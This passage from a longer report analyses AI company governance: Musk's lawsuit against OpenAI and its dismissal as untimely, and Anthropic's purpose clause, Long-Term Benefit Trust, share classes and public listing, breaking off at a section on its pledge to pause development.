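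If investors removed a director, the nonprofit would appoint the replacement. Investors would therefore have trouble taking over the board this way, but the threat of removal might make directors more attentive to the share price. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both the nonprofit's powers and the SSC's contractual rights will remain in force after a listing. The SSC's rights are harder for outsiders to assess because they depend on an unpublished contract.

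## Musk v. OpenAI and whether a founding promise can be enforced

The attorneys general of Delaware and California can take the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit to court if the directors neglect its mission. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, claimed a similar right as a donor. He argued that OpenAI had accepted his money on the promise that it would stay a nonprofit and share its technology. On 18 May 2026, a federal jury in Oakland, California, found that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed. Neither decided whether OpenAI had made the promise or broken it.

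### From 26 claims to two

Musk first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024 and withdrew the case in June, a day before a hearing on OpenAI's challenge to it. That August he filed a new case in federal court, and that case went to trial. With xAI as a co-plaintiff, he eventually made 26 claims against OpenAI, from breach of contract to racketeering. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed about half of them before the parties gathered evidence, according to OpenAI's motion for summary judgment (2025). The claims she dismissed included one that Musk had an express contract with the company. In October 2025 he dropped his claim that he had an implied one.

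Musk dropped his fraud claims days before the trial, as Bloomberg's reporters recount in Mekelburg and Burnson, in *Elon Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*. That left two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman:

- **Breach of charitable trust:** they had misused money that Musk gave for a particular charitable purpose.
- **Unjust enrichment:** they had kept a benefit from him that it would be unfair to keep, even without a contract.

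Microsoft was also a defendant, on the claim that it had knowingly helped with the breach.

Musk asked for up to $134 billion, though some news reports put the figure at $150 billion. He wanted the money to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, not to himself. He also asked the judge to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and undo the 2025 restructuring. These requests fitted his claim, because a donor who enforces a charitable trust normally gets compliance with its terms, not a refund. Granting them would also have badly damaged OpenAI, xAI's main rival.

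### Did OpenAI make a definite promise?

To win, Musk had to show that OpenAI made a definite promise, that he gave money on the terms of that promise, that OpenAI broke it, and that he sued in time. He alleged that OpenAI had promised to remain a nonprofit and to be open source. Neither term is in the mission sentence about benefiting all of humanity. He needed terms this specific because a judge can tell whether a company is a nonprofit much more easily than whether it benefits humanity.

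OpenAI's public documents gave Musk limited help. The founding announcement of December 2015, as Not for Private Gain quotes it, described OpenAI's research as "free from financial obligations", so that it could focus better on "a positive human impact". This explains why the founders chose a nonprofit, but it does not promise that OpenAI will never take investors' money. The announcement also reported that donors had committed $1 billion, although OpenAI received only about $133 million in contributions from 2016 to 2020. The original certificate of incorporation sounds more like a promise than the announcement does, but it committed OpenAI only to "seek" to open-source its technology when applicable.

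The founders' correspondence is more specific. In 2015 Altman suggested a project whose technology would belong "to the world via some sort of nonprofit" and whose staff would receive "startup-like compensation" if the project succeeded, so he was already combining a charity with private rewards. The founders agreed that the technology would belong to the foundation and that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

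By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for AGI, and they discussed creating a for-profit company. Gonzalez Rogers described the exchange that followed in her order of 15 January 2026, which FindLaw published as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. On 20 September 2017 Musk wrote that the others should either do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman replied the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Altman and Brockman also sent Musk assurances through Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI board member who worked for him.

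OpenAI argued that these statements were expressions of feeling and too vague to be promises. That argument is good if we consider only the wording, since Musk demanded a firm commitment and Altman expressed only enthusiasm. But Altman was answering an ultimatum about money, and a donor could reasonably have taken his reply as a yes.

Brockman's private notes are harder for OpenAI to explain. In November 2017 he wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they were "doing b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie". (A b-corp, or benefit corporation, is roughly what OpenAI's business became in 2025.) He also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him [Musk]" and, days later, that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

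Gonzalez Rogers held that a jury could read the notes as evidence of an intention to deceive. They could also show the writer working out what he could not honestly promise, and OpenAI did not announce a for-profit subsidiary until 16 months later. The notes matter most to a fraud claim, which depends on what the speaker intended. Once Musk dropped fraud, his most vivid evidence probably mattered less, because a charity can breach a trust without having lied to the donor.

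The judge never ruled on whether the promise existed. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, in March 2025 she refused to block OpenAI's planned conversion while the case went on, because it was "a toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. But Fortune (2025) reports that she offered an early trial because of the public interest and the possible harm if the conversion was unlawful. According to Local News Matters, she also agreed with Musk that "significant and irreparable harm" results when a nonprofit uses the public's money to become a for-profit. In NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), the Stanford law professor Joseph Grundfest took her to mean that "there might well be a charitable trust" but that she needed more evidence.

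### Did Musk's gifts carry terms?

A promise by OpenAI could have created a trust only if Musk's gifts depended on it. The judge and both sides worked from the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, a summary of trust law that American courts often follow. Under its rules, a gift to a charity creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. If a donor gives a hospital $1 million "to support medical research", the hospital holds the money in trust for research, whereas $1 million given with no stated purpose is an ordinary gift.

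OpenAI's best evidence was the paperwork for Musk's donations. Musk paid $5 million a quarter from 2016 into 2017, plus $12.7 million for office rent until September 2020. He first paid through YC.org, a charity that received money for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption, and later through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes a tax deduction immediately, but the fund then owns the money, so the donor can only recommend which charity receives it.

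OpenAI therefore argued that Musk had not legally given it any of this money, and that he could not attach conditions to money he no longer owned. It added that neither YC.org nor the funds had attached any conditions. OpenAI's tax returns and audited accounts reported no restricted gifts, and Musk, who had access to them, did not object. When his lawyers had to name the restrictions, they pointed to commitments already in the certificate and the Charter.

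That last point is difficult because every gift to a charity comes with the understanding that the charity will follow its stated purpose. If that understanding were enough to create a trust, anyone who gave OpenAI $20 in 2016 could claim to have created one. Gonzalez Rogers answered with the example of the hospital, where a gift for medical research creates a trust even though the hospital does research anyway. Likewise, a donor could give money to a nonprofit on condition that it remain a nonprofit. She left the question of whether Musk had done so for trial, because his own testimony that he attached the two terms was enough to put it in dispute.

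Musk gave OpenAI four Teslas and named the employees who should get them, and OpenAI gave the cars to those four as bonuses. If he had stated his conditions for the $38 million as clearly, much of the argument about terms would have been unnecessary.

### Can a donor sue a charity?

OpenAI also argued that even a donor who had set clear terms for a gift could not enforce them in court. California once let only its attorney general enforce charitable trusts. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), the state's supreme court allowed others with a "special interest" in a trust, such as a minority of its trustees, to sue as well. It reasoned that the attorney general would benefit from help, but it still wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by the general public.

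Whether a donor could sue after *Holt* was less clear. The 1959 *Restatement* expressly barred suits by a settlor, the person who creates a trust, but the 2012 version expressly allows them. OpenAI argued that no California court had adopted the change, and that a donor needs a reversionary interest, a right to get the property back. Musk had disclaimed any such right.

Much of the dispute was about *L.B. Research v. UCLA Foundation* (2005). A donor had endowed a UCLA professorship in heart and chest surgery to support basic research. Under the agreement, the endowment would move to another medical school if UCLA failed to meet the conditions. The donor sued over UCLA's failure to appoint someone qualified, and a California appeals court let the case proceed. OpenAI read this as a case about a donor's right to recover property. Gonzalez Rogers pointed out that the money would have gone to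 another school, not back to the donor.

She ruled that Musk could sue, both as a settlor and as someone with a special interest. She held that the donor-advised funds made no difference because they had passed the money on as he advised. She distinguished *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, in which a donor had sued his own fund over its fees. She also found that he could sue under section 5142 of California's Corporations Code because OpenAI, though a Delaware corporation, has its assets and main activities in California.

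The ruling matters to donors but is fairly open to challenge. It relies on a passing remark in *Holt* and on what the judge called a "modern trend". OpenAI cited a law review survey that found nearly all American authorities against donors who keep no right of return. Musk needed the ruling because he had tried and failed to obtain relator status, which is permission to sue on the attorney general's behalf.

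### Did OpenAI break its word?

Musk's evidence of a breach starts with OpenAI's announcement of its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019. OpenAI moved all its employees there, along with "substantially all" of the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed. Investors' profits were capped, but they could receive more than $250 billion before the nonprofit shared in the rest. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. It also got an exclusive one-year licence to sell one of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI could not open-source during that year.

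When Altman shared a plan for a commercial venture in March 2018, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about it. He wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that it could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Gonzalez Rogers treated this as part of the evidence that Microsoft might have known of a breach.

OpenAI replied that its mission was unchanged and that a nonprofit board still ran the company (Gold and Delouya, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, CNN, 2026). Law professors John Coates of Harvard and Daniel Hemel of New York University told the court that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit company. Coates said it had created around $200 billion in value for the nonprofit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

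Continued nonprofit control is a fair answer to the charge that OpenAI stopped being a charity. The $200 billion is a weaker answer, because a charity can become rich by doing something other than what its donors paid for. Neither point addresses the complaint about open source. OpenAI's defence to that complaint has to be that nobody promised Musk more than the certificate's commitment to open source "when applicable".

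OpenAI also used Musk's conduct against him. In early 2018 he had proposed that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow". OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that he had repeatedly pressed for a for-profit entity to compete with Google, tried to control it, and left when he failed. Altman testified that Musk wanted to be chief executive. This evidence weakens Musk's claim that nonprofit status was a fundamental condition of his gifts, since he was ready to give it up on terms that suited him. In his favour, the judge noted that he had insisted throughout the 2017 talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor".

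The lawyers also argued that Musk sued only after founding a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In February 2025, with the lawsuit under way, OpenAI rejected his $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets. A rival with a selfish motive can still be right about a broken promise. But the dispute shows why courts have been wary of letting private parties enforce a charity's purpose, since a competitor who had once donated could tie up a charity in court for years.

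### Why the jury found that Musk was too late

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, as The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* explains. Each period starts when the plaintiff discovers the wrong or should have discovered it. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the three counts cut-off dates of August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. These seem to apply, in order, to the trust claim, the unjust enrichment claim and the claim against Microsoft.

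Musk's position was that he understood what had happened only in 2023, when Microsoft announced an investment of $10 billion. A good deal of earlier evidence pointed the other way:

- He testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled", and he stopped his quarterly payments.
- Altman sent him a term sheet for the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019.
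- He then asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in "the for-profit arm of OpenAI".
- In September 2020, the month of his last payment, he wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and told him little. Altman had assured him that investors "should never expect a profit", and there is no evidence that Altman told him how high the cap was or how much the nonprofit had transferred. In January 2026 this was enough to get the case to trial, because a judge ruling on summary judgment must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the party opposing it. The jurors did not have to view it that way, and could reasonably think that someone who publicly called OpenAI captured in 2020 had good reason to investigate then.

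The nine jurors reached a unanimous verdict after about 90 minutes. It was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it immediately. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, which was why she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". Counting from the February 2024 state lawsuit would have moved the three-year cut-off back only six months, too little to help with anything on that list.

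Musk relied on what OpenAI did in 2019 as evidence of a breach. Because of the time limit on suing, the more obvious he made that breach look, the harder it was to explain why he had waited until 2024. Anyone who sues over gradual change in a charity's mission could face the same problem, because each step may seem too small to justify a lawsuit, and by the time the whole change is plain, the early steps are years old.

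Musk and his lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said they would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but it is unconfirmed whether they have filed. International Business Times reported a Ninth Circuit appeal during the summer, but that was in a separate case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres. An appeal on the time limit would be difficult because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact.

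### What the court decided and what it left open

| Question | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Did Musk have a contract with OpenAI? | The judge dismissed the express contract claim, and Musk abandoned the implied one | No trial on it |
| May a donor like Musk sue? | The judge ruled in January 2026 that he may | Decided, on standing |
| Did his gifts carry binding terms? | The judge found the facts in dispute | Undecided |
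| Did OpenAI break those terms? | The jury did not reach it | Undecided |
| Did Altman and Brockman deceive him? | The judge found enough evidence for a trial, and Musk then dropped the claims | Undecided |
| Did Microsoft knowingly help? | The judge found enough evidence for a trial, and the jury then found the claim late | Undecided |
| Did Musk sue in time? | The jury and the judge found that he did not | Decided, subject to any appeal |

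Both sides overstated the ruling. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said that the jury had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts", according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. The jury made no such finding about the promise or the mission. Musk called the ruling a "calendar technicality" and said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves "by stealing a charity". He is right that nobody ruled on the merits, but this means that his accusation was not upheld either.

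The verdict did not resolve a set of antitrust and advertising claims or OpenAI's counterclaims, which the judge had reserved for a later phase. These disputes concern competition between the companies, not OpenAI's founding purpose.

### Other donors, attorneys general and the public

A donor to another AI charity can cite the January ruling to argue that she may sue, but no other court has to follow it. If Musk appeals, OpenAI could also defend its victory by arguing that he never had the right to sue, and the Ninth Circuit might then reject the ruling. A donor would be much safer with a written agreement like the one in *L.B. Research*, which sets out the purpose of the gift and moves the money elsewhere if the charity abandons that purpose. A court could judge whether a charity had complied with "This gift is for AI research that the recipient will publish" far more easily than with "This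 gift is to benefit humanity". The donor should also object in writing as soon as the charity departs from the terms, and be ready to sue within the time limit.

The attorneys general were not plaintiffs in Musk's case, and the verdict depended on what Musk knew, so it does not prevent them from enforcing OpenAI's purpose. Their case would also be simpler, because they can rely on OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, while Musk had to prove that he had attached private terms to his gifts. OpenAI accepted this in its motion when it quoted *Pacific Home*, a 1953 California decision, for the rule that all the assets of a charitable corporation are "impressed with a charitable trust" by its stated purposes. OpenAI cited the rule to argue that this kind of trust does not give a donor the right to sue.

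Not for Private Gain, an April 2025 letter to the attorneys general from former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and nonprofit leaders, had based its argument on that public duty. That argument did not depend on anyone having made Musk a promise. The letter cites OpenAI's 2019 announcement of its for-profit subsidiary, in which the company said it was committed to its mission "legally and personally", however the world evolved. It also quotes Altman's 2017 statement that "the only people we want to be accountable to is humanity as a whole".

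The signatories wanted the attorneys general to keep their power to enforce that accountability. Musk's defeat strengthens their case because it shows how easily a private lawsuit over a charity's purpose can fail before a court considers that purpose.

Members of the public had no claim in the case and gained none from it, but the lawsuit revealed the founders' emails, Brockman's notes, the size of the profit cap and Kolter's account of the delayed models. OpenAI had not disclosed this information in its tax returns or on its website, and the attorneys general can use it whether or not Musk wins an appeal.

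## Anthropic's purpose clause, its trust and its changing safety pledges

Anthropic has never been a charity, so it has no donors like Musk, files no Form 990 and doesn't answer to an attorney general over its purpose. Its mission wording has force under corporate law only in its certificate of incorporation as a Delaware public benefit corporation. The wording changed once, early on, in the known versions of that certificate. Since then Anthropic has created a trust to elect most of its directors, withdrawn a promise to pause development, and sold stock to the public at a valuation of more than $1 trillion.

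### Two versions of the purpose clause

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, obtained successive versions of the certificate from the State of Delaware, and Willison (2026) compared their wording. In the earliest version, from 2021, Anthropic's specific public benefit is to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024 replaces that phrase with "for the long term benefit of humanity".

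Anthropic made the change after that first certificate and no later than 2023, when it announced its trust using the new wording, but the exact date is unconfirmed. The phrase itself was older, since Anthropic had already provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", the forerunner of the trust, in its 2021 investment documents. So the amendment probably brought the certificate into line with how the founders already described their aim.

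The new ending is still slightly better for anyone worried about safety. An AI company's ordinary work almost always brings about "technological improvement", so under the 2021 text a board could have defended releasing nearly any better model. The words "long term" give directors a reason to accept a loss this year to avoid a larger harm in ten years. But directors could also use those words to excuse harm now for the sake of later benefits.

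The first half of the clause has not changed, and it contains more that a court could apply. "Responsibly" describes how Anthropic must act, whereas the main sentence of OpenAI's purpose clause describes only a result. A stockholder could argue that a company that ignored its own failed safety tests had not developed AI responsibly, without having to prove that humanity ended up worse off. A judge could compare the company's conduct with its published policies and its rivals' practices. "Maintain" seems to extend the purpose beyond a model's release, to monitoring, fixing and perhaps withdrawing it.

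The word "develop" is more awkward, because Anthropic's purpose, unlike the OpenAI nonprofit's, is to build advanced AI. If Anthropic's directors concluded that nobody should build more powerful systems for a while, they would have to argue that responsible development sometimes means waiting, or rely on the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Either argument seems good enough for the safe harbour.

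### A safe transition through transformative AI

Anthropic also describes its mission publicly as ensuring that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. Unlike the purpose clause, this wording mentions safety. It also concerns an outcome for the world, so Anthropic could serve it by sharing research, supporting a law or not building AI.

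Anthropic's mission statement has no force in corporate law, because Delaware law requires directors of a public benefit corporation to weigh the public benefit identified in its certificate of incorporation. A stockholder who thought Anthropic was making the AI transition more dangerous would have to argue, in the certificate's terms, that the company had failed to develop AI responsibly.

Anthropic uses these versions interchangeably. When it announced that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, was joining the trust, it gave its mission in nearly the words of the certificate. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day the company's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was founded on the belief that powerful technology should serve "the benefit of humankind". These variations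 do little harm, as long as nobody mistakes them for changes in what the directors must do.

### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

A PBC's directors may sacrifice profit for the public benefit, but the people who want them to do so usually can't elect or remove them. When Anthropic announced the trust, it pointed out that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. It therefore made the trust a stockholder with no financial interest in the company.

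In 2023 Anthropic amended its certificate of incorporation to create a special class of stock, Class T, and issued it to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The stock carries the right to elect and remove some of the company's directors. The trust was to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Stein-Perlman notes in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (AI Lab Watch, 2024) that the trust was due to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce one until May 2024.

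Five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, control the stock. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees now choose their own successors for one-year terms. They must first consult the company's directors and chief executive, as Morley and colleagues explain. Paul Christiano, one of the first five, has since left and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.

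The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources they reasonably need. Anthropic may refuse in some cases, such as to protect a customer's confidential information or to avoid an expense far greater than the benefit to the trust. It must also tell the trust in advance about certain actions that could significantly alter the company. The trustees cannot veto these actions, though they can replace the directors they elected.

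The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust", which serves an aim and, unlike most trusts, has no beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees misbehave. Its aim is the same as Anthropic's, and the trustees must use their powers to see that the company responsibly balances the same three interests as any PBC, so they are not free to put safety above everything else. The directors they elect have the ordinary balancing duty, and Anthropic has disclosed no equivalent of OpenAI Group's rule that directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues.

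The trustees have an advantage over the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, most of whom also sit on the board of the business they oversee.

### Five classes of stock after the listing

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It published the prospectus on 26 October, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The board now has seven seats, and the trust elects directors to four of them through its single Class T share, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi calls one of those four seats "trickier" than the others.

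Anthropic's seven co-founders gained at least as much from the new arrangement as the trust did. A company they own, Founder LLC, holds one Class F share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes the five share classes, and Zvi adds some details about who holds them.

| Class | Holder | What it votes on | Share of profits |
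|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, one share | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, one share | Electing and removing its own directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | None |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

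Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and the majority decides how to use the Class F share. Any four founders therefore control more than half the vote on general matters, including elections for the three board seats that the trust does not fill. Google and Amazon each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and normally have no vote on the shares in that class.

Suppose the directors must decide whether to hold back a new model for six months. The four directors the trust elected want the delay, while the other three and most of the founders want to release the model now. The delay passes by four votes to three. Founder LLC cannot vote on Class T directors, so the founders cannot simply replace one of the four. But if the four wanted to release the model and the founders wanted to wait, the trust's majority might matter less, because Amodei runs the company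 day to day. Directors who wanted a faster release would have to order it over his objections or dismiss him.

The trust cannot dismiss him itself, as NDTV Profit points out, but its four directors could outvote the rest of the board. The safety and risk committee of that board currently consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Because the trust elects a majority of directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

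### Which votes can alter the trust

Morley and his co-authors, the lawyers who helped design the trust, describe three ways to change it. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on an amendment. Until the trust could elect a majority of the board, the trustees and the directors could also agree on one. A large enough majority of the stockholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent, a power Anthropic calls a "failsafe".

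Under the certificate that AI Lab Watch obtained, the stockholder vote needed 75% of the company's voting power until November 2025, or a majority in each of three groups: the founders' common stock, the preferred stock from the first large funding round, and the other voting preferred stock. After that date, the requirement rose to 85% of the voting power, or 75% of the founders' stock, half of the first-round stock and 75% of the other preferred stock. The trust's votes did not count towards the 75% or 85% of voting power.

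An amendment to the certificate's provisions on the trust also needed approval from at least 75% of the directors, which means four on a board of five. Once the trust had elected three of the five, at least two of them would have had to support any reduction in its powers, and the trust could remove directors who seemed likely to do so. The trustees would therefore have had a fairly strong defence against stockholders who wanted to change the certificate, much stronger than "failsafe" suggests.

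AI Lab Watch noticed that this fits poorly with Anthropic's statement that stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic may have been describing the trust agreement, a separate contract that may not require a board vote to amend. Morley and his co-authors write that the certificate, the trust agreement and the other main contracts use "a single, harmonized set of processes" for important amendments, which is evidence against this explanation. AI Lab Watch also reads a provision in the certificate as forbidding Anthropic to disempower the trust for as long as the trust's special stock exists, but calls this reading "crazy" because it would leave the detailed voting rules with little effect. A court would probably try to give effect to both the provision and the voting rules.

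These thresholds come from the certificate in force before the listing. The preferred stock classes they refer to are not among the five new classes, so the old formula cannot have carried over unchanged. Zvi reports that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust under the new arrangement. Employees vote through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

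If that is right, the power to override the trust has moved from a group that included outside investors to people who work at Anthropic. This is an improvement for anyone who feared that investors would abolish the trust to raise profits. It helps less against a danger the trust's supporters seldom mention, that founders and staff who sincerely believe in the mission might be wrong about a model and want nobody to stop them.

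The Class F share will disappear once most of the founders have gone, and the Class E shares will expire with it. The board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. Zvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point.

### Which vote can change the purpose clause

The rules that protect the trust do not seem to protect Anthropic's purpose clause. In the certificate that AI Lab Watch describes, the special thresholds apply to the provisions on Class T stock and to the article on amendments, and the purpose clause is in neither. If no other provision covers it, Delaware's ordinary rule applies, under which the board proposes a change and a simple majority of the voting stock approves it. Changing Anthropic's purpose would then have been easier than changing who elects its directors.

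It is unconfirmed whether the certificate that Anthropic adopted for the listing sets a higher threshold. If it doesn't, and if such an amendment counts as a general matter, Founder LLC's 50.1% would be enough to carry the stockholder vote even if every public investor voted no. Four founders could cast that 50.1%.

A board majority would first have to approve any weakening of the purpose clause. That takes four of seven votes, and only three directors hold seats that the trust doesn't fill, so at least one of the trust's four directors would have to agree, and one may be enough. The trustees could remove a director who was about to vote for the change if they learned of the plan in time and agreed among themselves. The founders alone could not weaken the clause, but its protection would depend on the trustees choosing four directors who would all refuse.

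No official outside the company seems to have a role in this, since Anthropic has not disclosed a state agreement like OpenAI's memorandum with California.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust loses its stock. Even if someone who does not share the mission acquires the Class T share, the directors would have to follow "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose", according to the Reuters report in The Standard. The wording of the purpose and the balancing duty would remain, but the new holder would choose most of the directors who do the balancing, and the safe harbour would protect those directors as much as it protects the current ones.

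### The lawyers' case and the critics'

Anthropic's argument for the trust starts from externalities, which are costs or benefits to people who are not part of a deal. Customers and suppliers can bargain with an AI company over price and terms, but someone killed by a terrorist whom a model helped had no such chance. Anthropic argues that the larger these effects are, the less sense it makes to let only people who want a return on their money choose the directors. It does not expect the trust to interfere in ordinary business, where it thinks safety and profit usually support each other, but intends it for rare decisions with very high stakes, such as whether to test a model for catastrophic risks or rush it to market.

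Morley and his co-authors call the trust a "modest experiment" and argue that a structure with so little precedent needs amendment rules so that mistakes can be corrected. The majorities required for an amendment rise over time because the company will know more about how the trust works and its technology will be more dangerous. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate".

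Critics answered that outsiders could not tell how strong the trust was. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked, since they could apparently override or abolish it on undisclosed terms. When the certificate became available, AI Lab Watch found no major problem in it and called this "a small positive update". But it thought most of the stockholders' power over the trust probably came from the trust agreement, which was still unpublished.

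The criticism is strongest on secrecy. A trust meant to reassure the public gives little reassurance if the public cannot read its terms, and Anthropic could presumably publish them with confidential details removed.

AI Lab Watch's other main worry seems weaker. The trust agreement lets the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, enforce the trust, and AI Lab Watch feared they could use this right to undermine it. But enforcing a trust normally means making the trustees obey its terms, and the agreement has to give the right to somebody because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue its trustees. The choice of enforcers is still odd, because if the trustees became too timid to challenge the company, the only parties with a known right to complain would be the company and its investors.

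Other critics think the trust should be easier to remove. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company that kept an independent board to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it in 2000. They argue that the board harmed investors and achieved the opposite of its mission. On this view, the danger is that people who appoint their own successors will make bad decisions about how much of other people's money to give up. They call the tension between investors and a mission's guardians "potentially unmanageable".

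Fried and Reiter therefore welcome what they call Anthropic's "kill switch", the power of a supermajority of investors to get rid of the trust. Fortune (2026) reports their conclusion that this makes Anthropic a better model than OpenAI, although the underlying conflict remains. The earlier essay treated the same power as the trust's main weakness. Which side is right depends on whether investors or trustees are more likely to make a serious mistake about AI, and one ice cream company's troubles are weak evidence on that. Fried and Reiter also wrote before the listing. If founders and employees now hold that power, it protects investors much less.

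No detailed answer from Anthropic to these objections has emerged. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports the closest thing to one. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Altman and then took him back, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and customers that the same could not happen at Anthropic. That would reassure an investor more than someone who wants the trust to have real power. The claim is also harder to maintain now that directors elected by the trust can form a majority and could vote to dismiss the chief executive.

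Zvi objects instead that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The first trustees included Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. Bernanke's expertise is in central banking and financial crises. He may well be good at standing up to powerful people in an emergency, but he would need others to tell him whether a model's test results were alarming.

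### What the prospectus tells investors

When a company puts its mission in a prospectus, its readers include investors who may buy the newly issued stock. Those who buy can sue the company over an important false statement in its registration statement, so lawyers tend to add warnings to every ambition the company states.

Anthropic defines developing advanced AI for humanity's benefit as its "Company Purpose" and uses the term 42 times in a 318-page document, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The company also states that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". In nearly 100 pages of risks, it warns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society, and that its own efforts to reduce them may fail. These warnings would make it hard for an investor to claim later that the company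 had guaranteed a good outcome.

Other warnings concern money and control:

- Pursuing the purpose may lead Anthropic to delay or abandon opportunities, even when this hurts near-term shareholder value, as NDTV Profit reports.
- Its structure may produce decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.
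- The interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other stockholders, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* relays from CNBC.
- Voting stockholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers, according to Jarvis (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

These warnings give the board somewhat more freedom to put the public benefit ahead of profit, because investors who bought stock after reading them will find it harder to complain if it does. But a warning that Anthropic may give up revenue does not commit it to giving up any, since the warning would be just as accurate if it never did.

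The prospectus also repeats the three interests that PBC directors must balance. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes the list, which begins with "the pecuniary interests of our stockholders". Anthropic did not use the listing to promise investors or the public that safety would come first.

Public shareholders will have almost no say through voting, and the Los Angeles Times concludes that they will have "zero voice" in how Anthropic is run. But the listing greatly reduced the stake they need to sue over the balancing duty. At the offer price of $83, it fell from about $22 billion of stock to $2 million, or about 24,100 shares. The lower threshold helps investors who believe Anthropic is neglecting profit as much as those who believe it is neglecting humanity.

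The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times, so they have less to gain financially than most people in their position. Dario Amodei's stake of about 245 million shares was worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and the pledge would still leave him about $4 billion. A desire to stay ahead of OpenAI could influence him more than the money.

### The promise to pause

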